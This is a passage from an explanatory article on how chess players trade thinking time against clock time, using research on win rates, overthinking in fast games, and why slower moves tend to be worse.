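Because the average reward rate is the wrong price for a chess player's time, Russek and colleagues measured the price from the results of games. For each time limit, they grouped moves by the player's remaining time, in bands of three seconds, and by the player's chance of winning on the board, in bands of 0.03. They then counted how often players in each group went on to win. They used only moves where the opponent had at least a minute left, or half a minute in 60-second games, so that a shortage of time on both sides would not hide the effect. If V(*T*, *U*) is the share of wins with *T* seconds left and a board position worth *U*, the cost of spending *t* seconds is

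cost(*t*) = V(*T*, *U*) − V(*T* − *t*, *U*)

The researchers estimated this cost from wins and losses, not thinking times, so they could not choose it to fit the players' behaviour. But the estimate compares different games, and players who are short of time may be worse off in ways that the engine's score misses.

The measured drop in winning chances from using up clock time grew more than in proportion to the time spent, and it was larger when less time was left. One simple formula with both properties is *a* × (*t*/*T*)^*b*, where *t* is the time spent, *T* is the time left and *b* is above 1. With the illustrative values *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, using up the whole clock in an even position turns a 50% chance of winning into a certain loss.

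A player in an even position with two minutes left could spend 30 seconds to find a move that improves their winning chances by 5 percentage points. Using a quarter of the remaining time lowers those chances by 0.5 × (1/4)², or about 3.1 points, which leaves a net gain of about 1.9 points. With one minute left, using the same 30 seconds would reduce their chances by 12.5 points, so the player should make the first move that came to mind.

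The formula also shows why thinking time should rise concavely with the gain from thinking. With two minutes left, a gain of 2 points justifies at most 24 seconds of thought, and a gain of 8 points justifies at most 48. Four times the gain justifies only twice the time because losing a second does more harm when less time is left. If every second lost did the same harm, the justified time would rise in proportion to the gain.

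Russek and colleagues used the measured win rates to calculate the longest worthwhile thinking time in the same way, as the largest *t* for which V(*T* − *t*, *U* + benefit) is at least V(*T*, *U*). This limit also rose with the benefit, at a decreasing rate. To turn limits into average thinking times, they had to assume how long each useful thought takes, so they multiplied the time Stockfish needed to find the move by 20,000. The resulting policy thought longer in games with more time or a larger bonus per move, as people did. Because they chose the multiplier freely, the similar shape of the results is better evidence than any match in seconds.

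### Where players depart from the policy

Under the policy, players should move faster and faster as their clock runs down. Real players responded less to the time they had left, and they moved more slowly in the middle of the game than at the start or end. Russek and colleagues suggest that players had decided on their opening moves in advance, so thinking early in the game was worth less than the engine-based estimate.

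Data from professional players support this explanation. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) excludes each player's first 15 moves and compares moves at the same stage of the game. Players spent almost six seconds longer on a move for each extra minute left on the clock.

The second misfit is harder to explain. When the time left, position value and benefit of thinking are the same, the policy prescribes the same thinking time regardless of the initial time limit, but people's thinking time varied with that limit. People may learn a typical pace for each kind of game and stay close to it even when the time they have left favors a different pace.

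Howard tested the size of the response directly. If players divide their time well, the last second they spend on a move should raise their chance of winning by as much as not having that second later lowers it. He estimated the loss from win rates, much as Russek and colleagues did, but separately for players of different strength. To estimate the gain, he matched moves by the same player at the same turn and with a similar engine score, but in games with different time limits, and measured how much better the slower moves were. The table shows the results in percentage points of winning chance. The estimated gain is an upper limit for the last second because it also averages in earlier seconds, which are more useful.

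| Time for the whole game | Cost of a second | Most it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.27 | 2.78 |
| 1 minute | 1.66 | 1.07 |
| 3 minutes | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 5 minutes | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 10 minutes | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 15 minutes | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Players clearly thought too long in the two fastest kinds of game. The shortfall at five minutes is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Howard roughly estimates that players took 40% too long in 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games, assuming the gain was half the cost. The same method gives about 25% with the one-minute figures in the table, though the true excess could be larger because the gain is an upper limit.

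Weaker players accounted for much of the overthinking. In the fastest games, losing a second from the clock hurt the weakest group three to six times as much as Howard's best estimate of how much thinking for that second helped them. For the strongest players, he could not detect a difference between the harm and the benefit at any time limit. Players also thought too long when their time was running low, which fits Russek and colleagues' finding that people don't speed up enough. These results from real play add to the laboratory evidence that people misallocate their time, but they also suggest that experts largely avoid the mistake.

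### Why longer thought goes with worse moves

Chess players' slower moves tend to be worse, though one might expect them to be better if players think longer where it helps. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals. In games with at least two hours per player, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the engine's best move. The difference was still 1.8 points after they controlled for the time left, how much searching the engine needed, and how far the best move was ahead of the second best. Fast games showed the same pattern. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) had earlier reported that blunders were more common on moves that took longer.

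Longer thought can go with worse moves even if thinking helps, because hard positions lead to both long thought and mistakes, and the engine's measures capture only part of what a human finds hard. Howard used his data to separate the effect of thinking from that of difficulty. Within three-minute games, each extra second went with a move about 0.04 pawns worse (a pawn is the usual unit of advantage in chess). But when he compared these with five-minute games, where players had more time for reasons unrelated to the position, each extra second made moves about 0.03 pawns better.

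Even grandmasters play better with more time. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compares 20 grandmasters in slow games and in blitz games against the same opponents. Their mistakes lost them an average of 0.20 pawns per move in the slow games and 0.38 in blitz. The paper also describes an experiment by Moxley and others in which players thought aloud for five minutes about each position. The stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. Thinking therefore changes the choice mainly in difficult positions, which is the assumption behind the benefit of computation.

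A long think can also be worthwhile even if it leads to a bad move. In *Science of Chess*, a vision scientist who blogs as NDpatzer recounts that Hikaru Nakamura spent almost 68 minutes on one move at the 2026 Candidates Tournament and then made a mistake. Whether that was too long depends on what he could have expected to find when he decided to keep thinking.

### Other explanations for the curve

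The concave relation has possible explanations other than clock time becoming more valuable as players use it up. According to Hick's law, people's response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. If positions with a larger benefit also offer more plausible moves, thinking time would level off even if players ignored the clock. NDpatzer points out that the curve also resembles Weber's law, by which a difference is harder to notice when the quantities are larger. Ten extra dots are easier to notice when added to ten than when added to a hundred, and players might likewise notice the difference between no benefit and some benefit more readily than between a large benefit and a larger one.

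Russek and colleagues reply that the cost of time also explains why people think longer in games with more time or a larger bonus. Hick's law alone does not explain this. But a player whose thinking time follows Hick's law could also have a simple habit of spending time in proportion to the clock. The increases of 0.67 and 6.7 seconds are both about 1.1% of the starting time, as such a habit would produce. The cost formula above also makes the longest worthwhile thinking time proportional to the time left. The concave shape is therefore consistent with sensitivity to costs but is weak evidence for it by itself.

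Other studies have used the gap between the best and second-best moves instead of the benefit of computation. Sunde and colleagues' 2022 figures imply that professionals spent about 35 seconds longer on a move when the top two options were equal than when one was a full pawn better. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), strong players' thinking time in fast games peaked when the gap was about a tenth of a pawn.

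This need not contradict the theory. Choosing correctly matters most when the gap is large, but a large gap often makes the best move obvious. If the opponent has just taken a queen and the player can take one back, every other move may be terrible, but the player has nothing to think about. The benefit of computation is zero there because the shallow search also finds the recapture. This benefit is large only when the best move is much better than a tempting alternative, so it measures what thinking can gain better than the gap does. The long thoughts over tiny gaps may still be partly wasted, although players can't see the gap as exactly as an engine does.

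Stockfish is an imperfect substitute for a human mind, and it predicts people's moves only 35–40% of the time. People also think a little, see what they have found, and decide whether to go on, rather than choosing once between no thought and a complete search. Still, Russek and colleagues found similar results with other engines and other ways of scoring moves. They also found that players' choices shifted on average from the shallow move towards the deep one as they took more time. These findings support the measure as an average over millions of positions, but they are little help in estimating how much a particular player could have gained by thinking about a particular position.

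### Acting as if one had done the sum

Players behave roughly as if they had weighed benefits against costs, but these results leave the actual process open.

One possibility is that players follow a stopping rule of the kind Sunde and colleagues discuss in their 2022 paper. They gather evidence about the moves until one looks sufficiently better than the rest, and accept weaker evidence when time is short. The woman in the hall follows a rule like this when she recalls bus trips. A player using such a rule would move quickly when the right move is obvious and think longer when they are unsure at first. They would also make more mistakes on slow moves, because those come from positions where the evidence was weak.

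Mistakes are better evidence of how players decide than successes are, because different shortcuts fail in different situations. In one-minute games, Lichess beeps and turns a player's clock red when ten seconds remain. Howard found that players moved faster and made larger mistakes after the beep, and that weaker players reacted more. The beep adds no information to what the clock already shows. Players who kept track of what each second was worth would have no reason to change pace when they heard it, so many probably don't keep track. Howard argues that the beep helps players because they had been moving too slowly, but he can't rule out that it makes some of them hurry too much.

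The strongest players may time their moves well because they can judge the value of another second of thought, or because long practice has fitted their habits to the usual time limits. Games with an unfamiliar time limit could distinguish these explanations. Players who rely on habit should at first keep their usual pace, while those who judge the value of a second should adjust from the first game.
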